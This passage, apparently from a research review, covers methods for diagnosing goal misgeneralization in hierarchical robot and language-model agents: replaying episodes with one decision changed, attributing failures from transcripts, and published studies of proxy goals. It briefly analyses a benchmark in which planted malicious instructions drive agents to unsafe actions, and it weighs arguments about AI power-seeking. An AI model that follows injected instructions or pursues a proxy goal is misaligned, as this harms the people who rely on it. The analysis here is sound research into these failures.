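A policy with no separate controller has no selection log, so researchers have to infer its choices from its movements. Xu and colleagues did this with π0.5, which they ran as an end-to-end policy that takes an instruction and moves the arm. In a single instruction, they told it to put some objects in a storage box and close it, then put another object on a plate. When given each task separately, the policy had succeeded in 16 of 20 trials of the box task and 27 of 30 trials of the plate task. It failed all 20 trials of the combined instruction.

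The researchers attributed 12 of the failures to task-identification errors, which include doing the wrong task or switching between tasks at the wrong time. The other eight were grounding errors, such as taking the wrong object within the right task. None was a purely physical failure. In one typical failure, the arm put the objects for both tasks in the box and stopped.

Identifying the task resembles a controller's job, but these results can't show controller misgeneralization in a hierarchical agent, because π0.5 had no interface where the researchers could read its choice. The arm's behaviour would fit either a proxy goal such as "put everything in the box" or a policy that had lost its place in a long instruction. In a hierarchical robot, the log would at least show whether the controller had called for the last object to go in the box.

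Movements can still be useful evidence when each trial contains one clear choice. In a simulated pick-and-place test, Xu and colleagues scored the policy separately on following the instruction and completing the task. The last column divides the completion score by the instruction-following score, assuming that every success also followed the instruction.

| π0.5 in simulation | Followed the instruction | Completed the task | Completed when it followed |
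|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 98% | 84% | 86% |
| New objects and surroundings | 62% | 50% | 81% |

The completion rate fell by 34 points, but when the policy followed the instruction, it finished the task almost as often as before. Most of the drop therefore came from the policy not following the instruction.

### Logs that are hard to interpret

Robot A's log is easy to read because its skills have names. A controller trained together with its skills may call them by number or by a latent vector, and the operator can't infer a goal from "skill 3, skill 3, skill 7" alone. The operator first has to find out what each skill does by calling it from many states and recording the effects. These tests have to be repeated under the shifted conditions, since a skill may have a different effect there. If a skill's effect depends heavily on the state it starts from, a single description may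 not be enough, and each log entry for that skill then needs its own.

Several skills can also have the same effect. Suppose a robot has ten walking skills, two for each of five docks, and its controller always picks the nearest dock but alternates between the two skills that lead there. If the operator assumes that only one skill in each pair means "nearest dock", that goal matches half of 100 choices and fits them 32 nats worse than random choice does. If the operator instead treats skills with the same effect as one option, the goal matches every choice and fits them 156 nats better than random choice does.

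The hardest problem is that different proxies can predict the same choices. If the nearest dock is also always the quickest to reach, "nearest" and "quickest" fit the log equally well, and another thousand parcels of the same kind won't distinguish them. The operator needs parcels for which the two proxies predict different docks, perhaps because a slow gate blocks the shortest route. With two docks and a 5% slip rate, each of those choices shifts the log-likelihood ratio by 2.9 nats, so five that all match the same proxy favour it by nearly 15 nats, or more than two million to one.

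## Changing one decision and running the episode again

Robot A's log shows that its controller named the nearest dock before most of the failed deliveries. But the controller also called "pick up" before every one of those failures, and nobody would blame the pick-up. To find out which decision caused a failure, an experimenter has to change that decision and see whether the outcome changes:

1. Choose a failed episode and one decision in it.
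2. Restore the world and the agent to their state just before that decision.
3. Replace the decision and nothing else.
4. Let the agent continue on its own, and record whether the task succeeds.
5. Repeat this many times, and do the same number of re-runs with the original decision left in place.

The effect of changing the decision is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original. Both versions need repeated runs because skills, and often controllers, don't behave identically each time.

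The experimenter also has to re-run the episode with the original decision, because some failures are bad luck. In training conditions, Robot A fails 11.5% of its deliveries because a skill fails by chance. If the experimenter re-runs one of those failed episodes, the robot succeeds about 88.5% of the time whether it takes the original route to the parcel or a different one, so the effect of the route is zero. An experimenter who re-ran the episode only with the different route would see most runs succeed and could mistake the original route for the cause of the failure.

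Replacing the whole controller with an oracle shows how much its choices reduce performance overall, but not which choice was responsible. With four calls per parcel an operator can probably guess, but with 20 they would need to re-run the episode with individual choices changed.

### Giving the agent a second chance

Researchers have developed this method mostly for language-model agents that work on a computer, where restoring a state is comparatively easy. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, simulated the back office of an online shop, in which agents pay refunds, handle recalls and correct stock records. When an agent failed, another model read the whole run, picked one step and proposed one replacement action. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. If *t* is the step, *a* the original action, *a*′ the replacement, and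 *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score with *k* = 5 is

effect = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*(*t*, *a*).

The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when the original action was simply replayed at a randomly chosen step, even after failures that often corrected themselves on a restart had been discarded. The best of 13 models gained 51.3 percentage points over this kind of control, averaged over 62 failures.

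In one 44-step run, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Most of the models rewrote the email at step 43, and seven of those rewrites led to success in all five runs, compared with one in five for the original. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none for the original step. Another model replaced a sound step by changing the amount of a refund at step 42, which led to no successes, compared with three when the refund was left alone.

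Corrections at steps 34 and 43 both helped, so a successful correction doesn't identify a single origin of the failure. Canale and Soulis therefore claim only to measure whether an intervention works. Five runs of each kind are also too few to judge one episode unless the difference is extreme. For example, four successes against one gives *p* = 0.21 on Fisher's exact test.

### Changing the choice, then the execution

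In a hierarchical agent, the experimenter can re-run each level separately. They can change the controller's choice and leave the skills alone, or keep the choice and let the skill run again. Take failed deliveries in which Robot A picked up the parcel and then named the nearest dock, and failed deliveries in which Robot B named the printed dock but didn't get there. Restoring each robot to the moment before the walk to the dock would give these success rates:

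| Re-run from just before the walk to the dock | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Controller decides again | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Experimenter names the printed dock | 94.1% | 11.3% |
| Same choice, skill runs again | 0% | 11.3% |
| Same choice, oracle carries out the walk | 0% | 97.0% |

The table assumes that Robot A's controller has a 12% chance of picking the printed dock on each decision, and that Robot B's walking skill has an 11.6% chance of working on each run. If the controller always picks the same dock for the same parcel, the first figure for Robot A is zero.

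If the controller names the printed dock instead, Robot A succeeds 94.1% of the time, because walking and putting down each work 97% of the time (0.97² = 94.1%). This change can't help Robot B, whose controller had already named that dock. Running Robot B's skill again shows that the failure wasn't bad luck, since a working skill that had failed once by chance would bring the success rate to 94.1%. Replacing the skill with an oracle for that single walk then shows that the rest of the episode was sound.

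As with a full controller swap, Robot A's 94.1% isn't enough to show a proxy goal, so the experimenter still needs to examine the pattern of choices in the log.

### Redrawing a decision

*Causal Agent Replay* provides five ways to intervene on a step of a language-model agent's run:

- draw the action again from the same model;
- force a particular action;
- replace the result that a tool returned;
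- edit the history that the agent sees;
- switch to another model from that step onwards.

Resampling the action is the null comparison, because it changes only the random draw. For each step in turn, the program keeps the earlier actions fixed, resamples the action at that step, runs the rest of the episode several times, and estimates how much the probability of a bad outcome falls.

Redrawing an early step also reruns every later step, which may then go differently, so an irrelevant early decision can seem to matter. The program therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a redraw still has a clear effect, on the grounds that the outcome was settled after that step.

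For a Robot A delivery that failed because the robot went to the wrong dock, redrawing from the first call would succeed 10.6% of the time. Redrawing would succeed 11.0% of the time from the pick-up and 11.3% from the choice of dock. It would never succeed from the put-down, because the robot is already at the wrong dock. The rule correctly selects the choice of dock, but 20 re-runs from that decision have a 9% chance of producing no successes. If the controller named the printed dock only 1% of the time, that chance would be 83%. Redrawing is therefore least informative about a controller that follows its proxy most consistently. Forcing the printed dock would reveal the effect in either case.

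The published validation uses only small synthetic models in which the cause is known. In a three-step model, the program identified the decisive middle step. In another, the run goes bad only if two steps both go wrong. The stated total effect of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so its effect is 0.91, while redrawing only the later step has an effect of 0.70. These add up to far more than the total. The program's Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact 0.455 for each step. These results show that the calculation works when the model is simple and exactly known, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on a robot or even a real language-model agent.

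### When one lucky replacement is enough

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a looser criterion. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes up to three small corrections. The program tries them one at a time, recomputing the later steps, and counts the original step as responsible if any of the three turns failure into success:

responsibility = max over *k* of 1[success with replacement *k*].

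This can blame a sound step. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding whatever the replacement, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Suppose Robot B's controller correctly called "walk to dock 4", and the proposed replacements only reword it, as in "go to dock 4". The walking skill occasionally works, so each attempt has an 11.3% chance of success. With three attempts, at least one succeeds in 30% of these failures, and the criterion then counts the correct choice as a controller error. With ten attempts, this happens in 70% of them. Comparing average success rates avoids the problem because the original wording also succeeds 11.3% of the time.

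This method can also misidentify a sound step as the mistake if the step's replacement corrects an error made elsewhere. If an agent miscalculates in step 2 of a maths problem, a replacement for step 5 may contain the right result. More re-runs wouldn't solve this, because the replacement does change the outcome. Bonagiri and colleagues showed the correct answer to the model that proposed corrections, but instructed it not to use the answer directly. Removing the answer lowered the success rate of proposals by 21 points on one web-search benchmark and by 6 on another, but not on maths or programming.

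CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs on four benchmarks. Only the 201 repairs on the programming benchmark were tested by executing the result. For the other 354, a language model predicted the outcome. People checked 30 repairs from each of the two web-search benchmarks and confirmed 20 of the 22 clear cases on one and 25 of the 29 on the other.

Bonagiri and colleagues also report that 68% to 84% of the steps they flagged had a replacement that rescued the run. By their definition this should be 100%, because a step is flagged only if a replacement rescues the run. Perhaps they tried new replacements and some of the original rescues didn't recur, as we would expect if luck had played a part.

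### What a transcript can show

Re-runs take a lot of resources, and much of the research on failing agents relies on people or language models reading finished transcripts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. They define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. Testing this directly would require a re-run, but three experts instead read the logs and reasoned about what a correction would have done, without re-running any episodes. This took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. The best automatic methods agreed with the experts on the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and on the step in only 14.2%.

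MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (Cemri et al., 2025), classifies failures but does not locate them. It sorts 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes MAST's three broad categories as system design problems, poor coordination between agents, and missing or incorrect checks of results.

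Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They point out that MAST reports frequent verification failures in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that, among its own agents, the label "incorrect verification" applied to 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with one model, and to 94% and 50% with another. The label is clearly associated with failure, but some of that association would exist even if better checking could not have prevented the failure, because an agent that submits a wrong answer has almost by definition checked it badly.

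To illustrate the problem, Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed 24,000 runs from a benchmark of attacks on agents. They asked whether malicious instructions are more dangerous in responses from online services or in local material such as files and stored memory. Service responses carried the instructions in 84.9% of the runs that ended in an unsafe action, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used service responses, so the high share does not by itself show that they are more dangerous. Adjusted for attack type and risk type, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high with service responses as with local material, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or with an effect in either direction.

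An operator could make the same mistake with Robot A by blaming cardboard boxes because they are involved in 85% of its failures. If 85% of all parcels are cardboard boxes, the robot fails on them at the same rate as on other parcels.

This example shows that a striking count can mislead, but not that any particular conclusion from MAST or Who&When is wrong. The data were too poor to evaluate by Pakhomov and Nijkamp's criteria, partly because they could find the point where the agent first encountered the instructions in only 69.3% of runs with local material. They also acknowledge that they didn't apply their proposed standard in this analysis, which is to continue the same agent from the same restored state and change only the supposed cause.

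Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a different weakness in step labels. A rule that always attributes the failure to the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined. It did little better than chance on failures where they could confirm the decisive step by replay, meaning an action after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of the 596 failures in their own customer-service data had such a step. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while success was still possible.

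Reading transcripts is still worthwhile because a reader can examine failures that nobody can re-run and notice causes that an experimenter wouldn't have thought to test. Readers also often agree. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people using categories from MAST independently looked for the earliest step worth correcting in 536 failures, and all three chose the same step 73.9% of the time. One correction guided by such evidence repaired 20.15% of the failures, while up to three complete new attempts without targeted corrections repaired at most 6.90%. The targeted corrections also contained specific advice, so the choice of step may not account for all of the difference, but the readings evidently contained useful information.

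*DoVer* (2025) combines the two approaches by forming a hypothesis from the log and then testing it with an intervention, which seems the sensible way to divide the work. Another option is to create failures with a known cause. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Its designers kept only the runs in which the error changed the outcome. Diagnoses made from the logs can then be scored against a tested cause, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

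### Restoring the state

A re-run is reliable only if the state is restored exactly, and a restored state can look identical to the original when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They continued each from its saved copy with a fixed script and compared the result with the original run. With a 5% tool-failure rate, 9 continuations differed from the original, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault. The continuations differed because the saved file omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched.

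None of these differences changed the final grade, because the script retried failed calls. We don't know whether they would have changed the conclusions of an experiment with a real controller. A simulated robot has similar hidden parts, such as the controller's memory and any state a skill carries from one moment to the next. Replaying an unchanged episode and comparing it with the original is an easy way to check for them.

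Even careful replay may not reproduce the failure. Luan and colleagues reproduced the same failure in 68.0% of complete reruns and 80.8% of replays from recorded results. In the remaining fifth of replays, an experimenter could mistake chance variation for the effect of a correction.

Physical robots present a more basic obstacle, because their earlier state can't be restored exactly. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, list hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on restoring an agent's state, and a warehouse has all three. For example, a crushed parcel can't be restored, and a battery can't be returned to exactly the same condition. The experimenter can set up the scene again by hand, but should alternate randomly between the original and the replaced decision so that small errors in the setup affect both equally.

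Experimenters can also test the decision without restoring anything. For each new parcel that Robot A picks up, a coin toss could decide whether the controller chooses the dock or the experimenter names the printed one. The expected success rates are again 11.3% and 94.1%. This measures the decision's average effect over many parcels, but it can't explain a particular failure.

### When one correction is not enough

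After an experimenter corrects one decision, a controller with a proxy goal may return to that goal at the next. This wouldn't happen to Robot A, because once it is at the printed dock, that dock is also the nearest. But suppose another robot's controller chooses a direction at each of four junctions, takes the turn towards the printed dock only 12% of the time, and has to get all four turns right. Ignoring skill failures, correcting only the first junction gives a success rate of 0.12³, or 0.2%. Correcting the first two gives 1.4%, the first three 12%, and all four 100%. An experimenter who corrected only one junction at a time would find almost no effect, although the controller caused nearly every failure.

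When single corrections fail, the experimenter should hold the correction in place for two, three or more decisions in a row and record what the controller does when it regains control. If it heads back to the nearest dock from several different places, random error is a poor explanation, but the experimenter still has to rule out a consistently misread label.

Canale and Soulis saw something similar when models watched a run live and could intervene once. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly made the agent read a document or an order, often early in the run. This left the later decision to the agent, which could repeat its mistake. The model's interventions gained 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards.

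Other failures need changes at both levels, as Robot E's usually do. Naming the printed dock raises its success rate only to 11.3%, because its put-down skill usually fails when the robot arrives from the side. Perfecting only the put-down doesn't help if the robot is at the wrong dock. With both changes, 97% of deliveries succeed. Five of Canale and Soulis's 62 failures may also have needed two changes, since none of the 13 models could repair them with a single action, though the models may just have missed the right one.

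Testing every pair of changes soon becomes impractical. An episode with 20 decisions has 190 pairs, and re-running each pair 20 times would take 3,800 episodes. The selection log and the isolated skill tests can shorten the list. For example, experimenters can pair each wrong choice only with a skill known to fail in the situation the right choice would have led to.

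## What published experiments have shown so far

Researchers have applied most of these designs to hierarchical agents, but usually to find out why a success rate is low, not what goal the controller is pursuing. Attributing a failure to controller misgeneralization requires showing four conditions after a shift: the skills work, a better sequence of them exists, the controller doesn't choose it, and the controller's choices fit a proxy goal. Six searches in October 2026, five of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, found no study that establishes all four for an agent with a separate controller. The search terms covered hierarchical reinforcement learning, managers and workers, options and inner alignment (whether a system's learned goal matches its training goal), language-model agents, and robot planners.

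This search was too small to rule out the existence of such a study. It did not include the terms "shortcut learning", "spurious correlation" or "frozen skills", which other researchers might use for the same experiment, and a result in an appendix would be easy to miss. The subject is also new. Langosco and colleagues presented their 2022 results as the first explicit empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and their agents had no hierarchy.

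### Subgoals that no skill can reach

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiments, which concern impossible subgoals. The agents generate possible future states and choose their targets from among them. This work also appears in Zhao's thesis.

Their main test environment, SwordShieldMonster, is a grid in which the agent must find a sword and a shield and then reach a monster, while avoiding lava that ends the episode. Reaching the monster without both items also ends the episode. The agent can't drop an item, so picking up the sword cuts it off from every state in which it has no sword. Targets can therefore be impossible in two ways:

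- A permanently impossible target matches no state of the game, such as a grid with no agent in it.
- A temporarily impossible target is a real state that the agent can't reach from its present one, such as holding neither item when it already holds both.

The researchers tested two existing planners, each with a lower-level policy that moves the agent towards the chosen target. Skipper generates a set of candidate targets, links them into a graph, estimates the reward and travel time along each link, and picks the next target on the best path. LEAP searches for a whole chain of subgoals leading to the goal, so one impossible subgoal can make the plan fail.

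In the Skipper experiment, each agent trained for 1.5 million steps on 50 fixed 12-by-12 grids with a lava difficulty of 0.4. The test used 20 new grids at each difficulty of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The average difficulty of these 80 episodes matched training, though the agent now always started far from the monster with neither item. Every grid had a solution. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

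About 3% of the generated targets were permanently impossible and about 5% temporarily so. Even these low rates can cause problems because a planner compares many candidates. If each of 20 candidates independently has an 8% chance of being impossible, at least one will be impossible 81% of the time. The planner may also overrate that candidate. Agents of this kind usually learn travel times only for targets they have reached, so their experience doesn't correct false estimates for unreachable ones.

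Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator, a small network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. If *D*(*s*, *g*) is the number of steps from state *s* to target *g*, and the agent has just moved from *s* to *s*′, the evaluator moves its estimate towards

*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s*′, *g*).

*D*(*s*′, *g*) is zero if *s*′ is the target and infinite if the episode has ended somewhere else. With an impossible target, the count never reaches zero, so the estimate keeps growing until the planner can reject the target. This works only if the evaluator is trained on impossible targets, so a quarter of its training examples used targets taken directly from the generator, and another quarter used states from other episodes of the same task.

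With the evaluator, both planners chose impossible targets significantly less often and did better on new grids. The paper plots both results as curves over training. LEAP's results come from smaller, 8×8 grids because it failed too often at full size for the researchers to analyse.

Choosing an impossible target is a different fault from Robot A's. Robot A's log shows a series of completed subgoals. When an agent that holds the sword heads for a state in which it doesn't have the sword, no skill could get it there, so the log shows subgoals that it never completes. Skipper is also still planning a route to the monster, which is the intended goal, but it is wrong about which routes exist. The evaluator would not help Robot A, because the nearest dock is about the easiest target in the warehouse to reach.

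Zhao's 2025 thesis treats goal misgeneralization as one form of "delusional" planning. On this view, an evaluator reduces goal misgeneralization by rejecting bad targets. It also reduces capability failures, because judging whether a target is reachable is a capability. But Zhao adds that the work "was not established on this perspective". The argument holds for misgeneralized targets that the agent can't reach, so it doesn't cover CoinRun, where the agent could easily reach the end of the level.

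The experiment therefore shows a controller making bad choices after a shift, in grids that always had a solution. It measures how accurately the agent estimates distances, but not how often the lower-level policy reaches a possible target, and it doesn't identify a proxy goal. An experimenter could fill both gaps with a small change, by keeping the monster in one corner throughout training, then moving it and measuring how well the agent's own policy reaches each square. The grid is small enough to calculate this exactly, as the researchers already did to check the agent's distance estimates. If Skipper then kept choosing reachable targets on the way to the empty corner, the fault would look much more like Robot A's.

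### What agents without a hierarchy prefer

Research on single-network agents is more advanced. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 learned one goal and 96 learned two in sequence. Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Each agent completed 100 episodes for each of 276 object pairs, or 27,600 episodes in total.

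Training had never rewarded a choice between two unfamiliar objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted its choices with

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C. The agent should then choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't fit this pattern. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of cases, so its preferences were mostly consistent.

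Shape influenced these preferences more than colour did. The agent also kept its goal from the first stage of training after the second stage, even when the two goals shared no features. When they did share a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. As a result, reversing the order of the two goals in training could noticeably change the agent's preferences.

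An operator could apply the same scoring to a selection log by offering a controller two docks at a time. The results also suggest that a controller that learned to deliver to the nearest dock before it learned to read labels might keep some preference for nearness. But this extrapolates from small agents that use the same network to choose and to navigate. In such an agent, poor navigation can look like a preference, because an agent that often gets lost on the way to blue rings will seem to prefer other rings. If the skills were separate from the controller, the operator could measure this effect and remove it.

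### The main studies against the four conditions

The table compares the main experiments against the four conditions. For agents without a separate controller, the last two columns describe the agent's overall behaviour.

| Study | Separate controller | Skills work after the shift | Better sequence available | Controller misses it | Choices fit a proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | No | Visible, not tested separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
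| Shah and colleagues, spheres | No | Visible, not tested separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | No | Inferred from other scores | On most levels | Yes | Yes |
| *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* | No | Not tested separately | Not tested | Not tested | Consistent preferences |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Not scored separately | A route exists | Yes | No |
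| Ahn, Choi and colleagues, mazes | Yes | Mostly, but no shift | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caselli and colleagues, Hi-LeWM | Yes | Mostly, but no shift | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues, EDITH | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yin and colleagues, PartInstruct | Yes | No | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| *LADDER* | Yes | Often not | Slightly better | Sometimes | No |

In these studies, researchers identified a proxy goal only in agents without a separate controller. "No" in the last column means that the study gives no evidence of a proxy goal, not that the researchers looked for one and ruled it out.

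Scoring the agent by the proxy's own reward, as in the minimax-regret experiments, is the most direct check for a proxy in these studies. The same check would work on a controller's choices in any of the last six studies, provided researchers first named a plausible proxy and built episodes around it.

### Why the complete experiment is missing

One likely reason is that few learned hierarchies are in use. Henaff and colleagues note that researchers routinely train single-level agents on billions of samples but typically train hierarchical ones on only millions. Adding a hierarchy also doesn't always improve performance. When Henaff and colleagues gave both levels of their own system only the task reward, it did no better than single-level agents.

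Many robot builders prompt a general-purpose model to act as the controller instead of training one. EDITH's controller, for example, received each person's request directly and had never been rewarded for serving muffins. The standard setup for goal misgeneralization, in which a proxy and the intended goal earn the same reward throughout training, doesn't directly apply to it. A prompted model may still bring habits from its earlier training, but an experimenter who didn't control that training will struggle to identify a proxy that fit it.

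Planners that learn from labelled examples are easier to test because the experimenter can choose what the examples have in common. *TouchWorld* (2026) describes a robot with such a planner. The paper scores the planner's choice of subtask separately from the robot's ability to carry it out, and notes that a correct subtask may still be beyond what the lower-level policy has learned to do. If the right object had been on the left in every training example, the same scoring could show whether the planner had learned "choose the left one".

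Unreliable skills are another obstacle. In *LADDER*, physical skill was the main limit for both the camera-checking system and VoLo, whose controller's mistakes accounted for only 13.8% of subgoals. An engineer with a similar robot has good reason to fix the skills first.

Weak skills can also distort what a controller learns. *SCOPE* (2025) describes an agent for text-based environments in which a manager proposes subgoals and an "employee" carries them out. During reinforcement learning, the manager found easier subgoals that the employee could complete. A version without a manager to adjust the plan succeeded only 24% of the time. Someone reading the trained manager's log might think it was pursuing a proxy goal, when it was sensibly adapting to an unreliable employee. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning and advises testing the skills independently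 "before blaming the manager".

Reporting habits explain part of the gap, though less than they once would have. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) compares how the designers of several two-level robot systems assessed the link between planner and executor. It lists an attribution of failures for one system, HAMSTER, and for others either a qualitative diagnosis or tests that remove guidance or add noise to the goals. These assessments go beyond a success rate, but they test whether the plan affects the robot's movements, not what the planner is trying to achieve. The link can fail, as it did in the paper's own system, where the planner's waypoints at first had almost no influence on the final actions.

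Engineers also can't rely on an existing tool to detect a wrong goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, considers process reward models, which score the individual steps of an agent's work. The evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and, according to the review, doesn't show that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long run. Such a model would probably score each of Robot A's steps well, since picking up a parcel and carrying it to a dock are both reasonable.

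Finally, the effect may be rare. Experimenters who demonstrated it in single-level agents usually arranged for the proxy and the intended goal to agree in all or nearly all of training, and real training data may be more varied. Published examples are also a selected sample, and they don't show how many attempts failed to produce the effect. The full title of a LessWrong discussion of Shah and colleagues' work, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, includes the question of whether the results took much "coaxing".

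The effect can also be temporary. One example in that discussion is an agent that keeps learning as it acts. It learns to chop down trees as fast as possible and wipes them out, although harvesting them slowly would have earned more. The trees eventually grow back and the agent recovers, so a test at the end could miss the failure.

The lack of suitable tests seems a better explanation than rarity. None of the hierarchical studies in the table compares the controller's choices with a named proxy goal in episodes built to separate that proxy from the intended goal, so they could have missed a proxy even if every controller had one. They therefore provide almost no evidence of how common the effect is.

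### Agents that could be tested now

Agents suitable for these experiments exist. Henaff and colleagues used their system, Scalable Option Learning, to train a controller together with two skills on the dungeon game NetHack for 20 billion frames. One skill earned reward for raising the game score and the other for regaining health, while the controller earned reward for the score alone. At each decision, the controller picked a skill and how long to run it, from 1 to 128 steps.

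Henaff and colleagues also measured what each skill achieved per call. The score skill gained points and explored new dungeon levels but lost health on average, and the health skill recovered it. Repeating these measurements after a shift would test whether the skills still work. The researchers didn't test the agent under a shift because they aimed to show that hierarchical training works at this scale.

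TreasureDash, one of the smaller tasks, would be a convenient place to begin. The agent has 40 steps in a hallway with 20 piles of gold worth 1 point each. Taking the stairs earns 20 points and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect 8 piles and then leave, for 28 points, and the trained agent came close to that. But its controller could have learned at least two rules, "leave after eight piles" or "leave while there is still time to reach the stairs", which lead to the same behavior throughout training.

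To separate them, an experimenter could spread the gold out so that only four piles fit into the round trip, making the best score 24. A controller that kept collecting until the eighth pile would still be in the hallway when time ran out and would miss the 20 points for the stairs. The experimenter would also test the gold skill and the stairs skill separately in the new hallway, and run the task with an oracle that sends the agent back after four piles. If both skills passed and the oracle run scored about 24, that controller would meet all four conditions.

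In this system, a single neural network serves as the controller and all the skills, and an extra input sets which role it performs. Replacing the controller's choices is still simple, but retraining the controller would also change the skills. An experiment that depends on retraining the controller would need separate weights for the skills.

The agent in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) is a better fit for that purpose. Its designers freeze the skill policy, train a new controller on top of it using the task's reward, and test how well the combination handles different layouts. In *HERAKLES* (2025), the controller can call a skill only once the system counts it as mastered, so training includes a rough skill check, although mastery in training doesn't guarantee success after a shift. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) makes the log easier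 to read. Its controller sends the lower level a latent vector, which the researchers can turn into an image. In Pong, for example, the image showed a higher score on the scoreboard. However, the paper notes that the vectors may also contain information about speed, which a still image can't show.

### Does the evidence come only from simple systems?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that many examples of goal misgeneralization "rely crucially on the use of very simple systems". Thorstad expects misgeneralization to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. A small agent may learn to pursue keys as an end in themselves, but any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about this strategy, it rejected the strategy and gave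 the right reason.

The objection partly applies to the robots discussed here. The controllers in *LADDER* were general-purpose models, and their recorded mistakes were mostly in judging whether a subgoal was finished. The experiments on single-level agents also support the point about variety, since adding enough distinguishing levels to training greatly reduced the problem.

But explaining the right choice when asked is different from making it in the middle of a task, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's neglected block measurements showed. Shah and colleagues' examples also include a large language model, Gopher. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the model evaluated arithmetic expressions and could ask the user for the value of any unknown variable. When an expression had no unknown variables, it still asked a redundant question before answering, as if it had to ask at least one. The fault is mild,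 Gopher is now an old model, and no separate controller was involved, but the example shows that a large model trained on a great deal of text can make this kind of mistake.

Thorstad also argues mainly against a much larger claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that goals may misgeneralize "to some degree" in new environments, which is enough for a robot to take parcels to the wrong dock. Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning are simple systems with narrow training, so evidence from simple systems is relevant to them. The objection still applies to prompted language models, at least until someone tests one as a controller of skills that are known to work.
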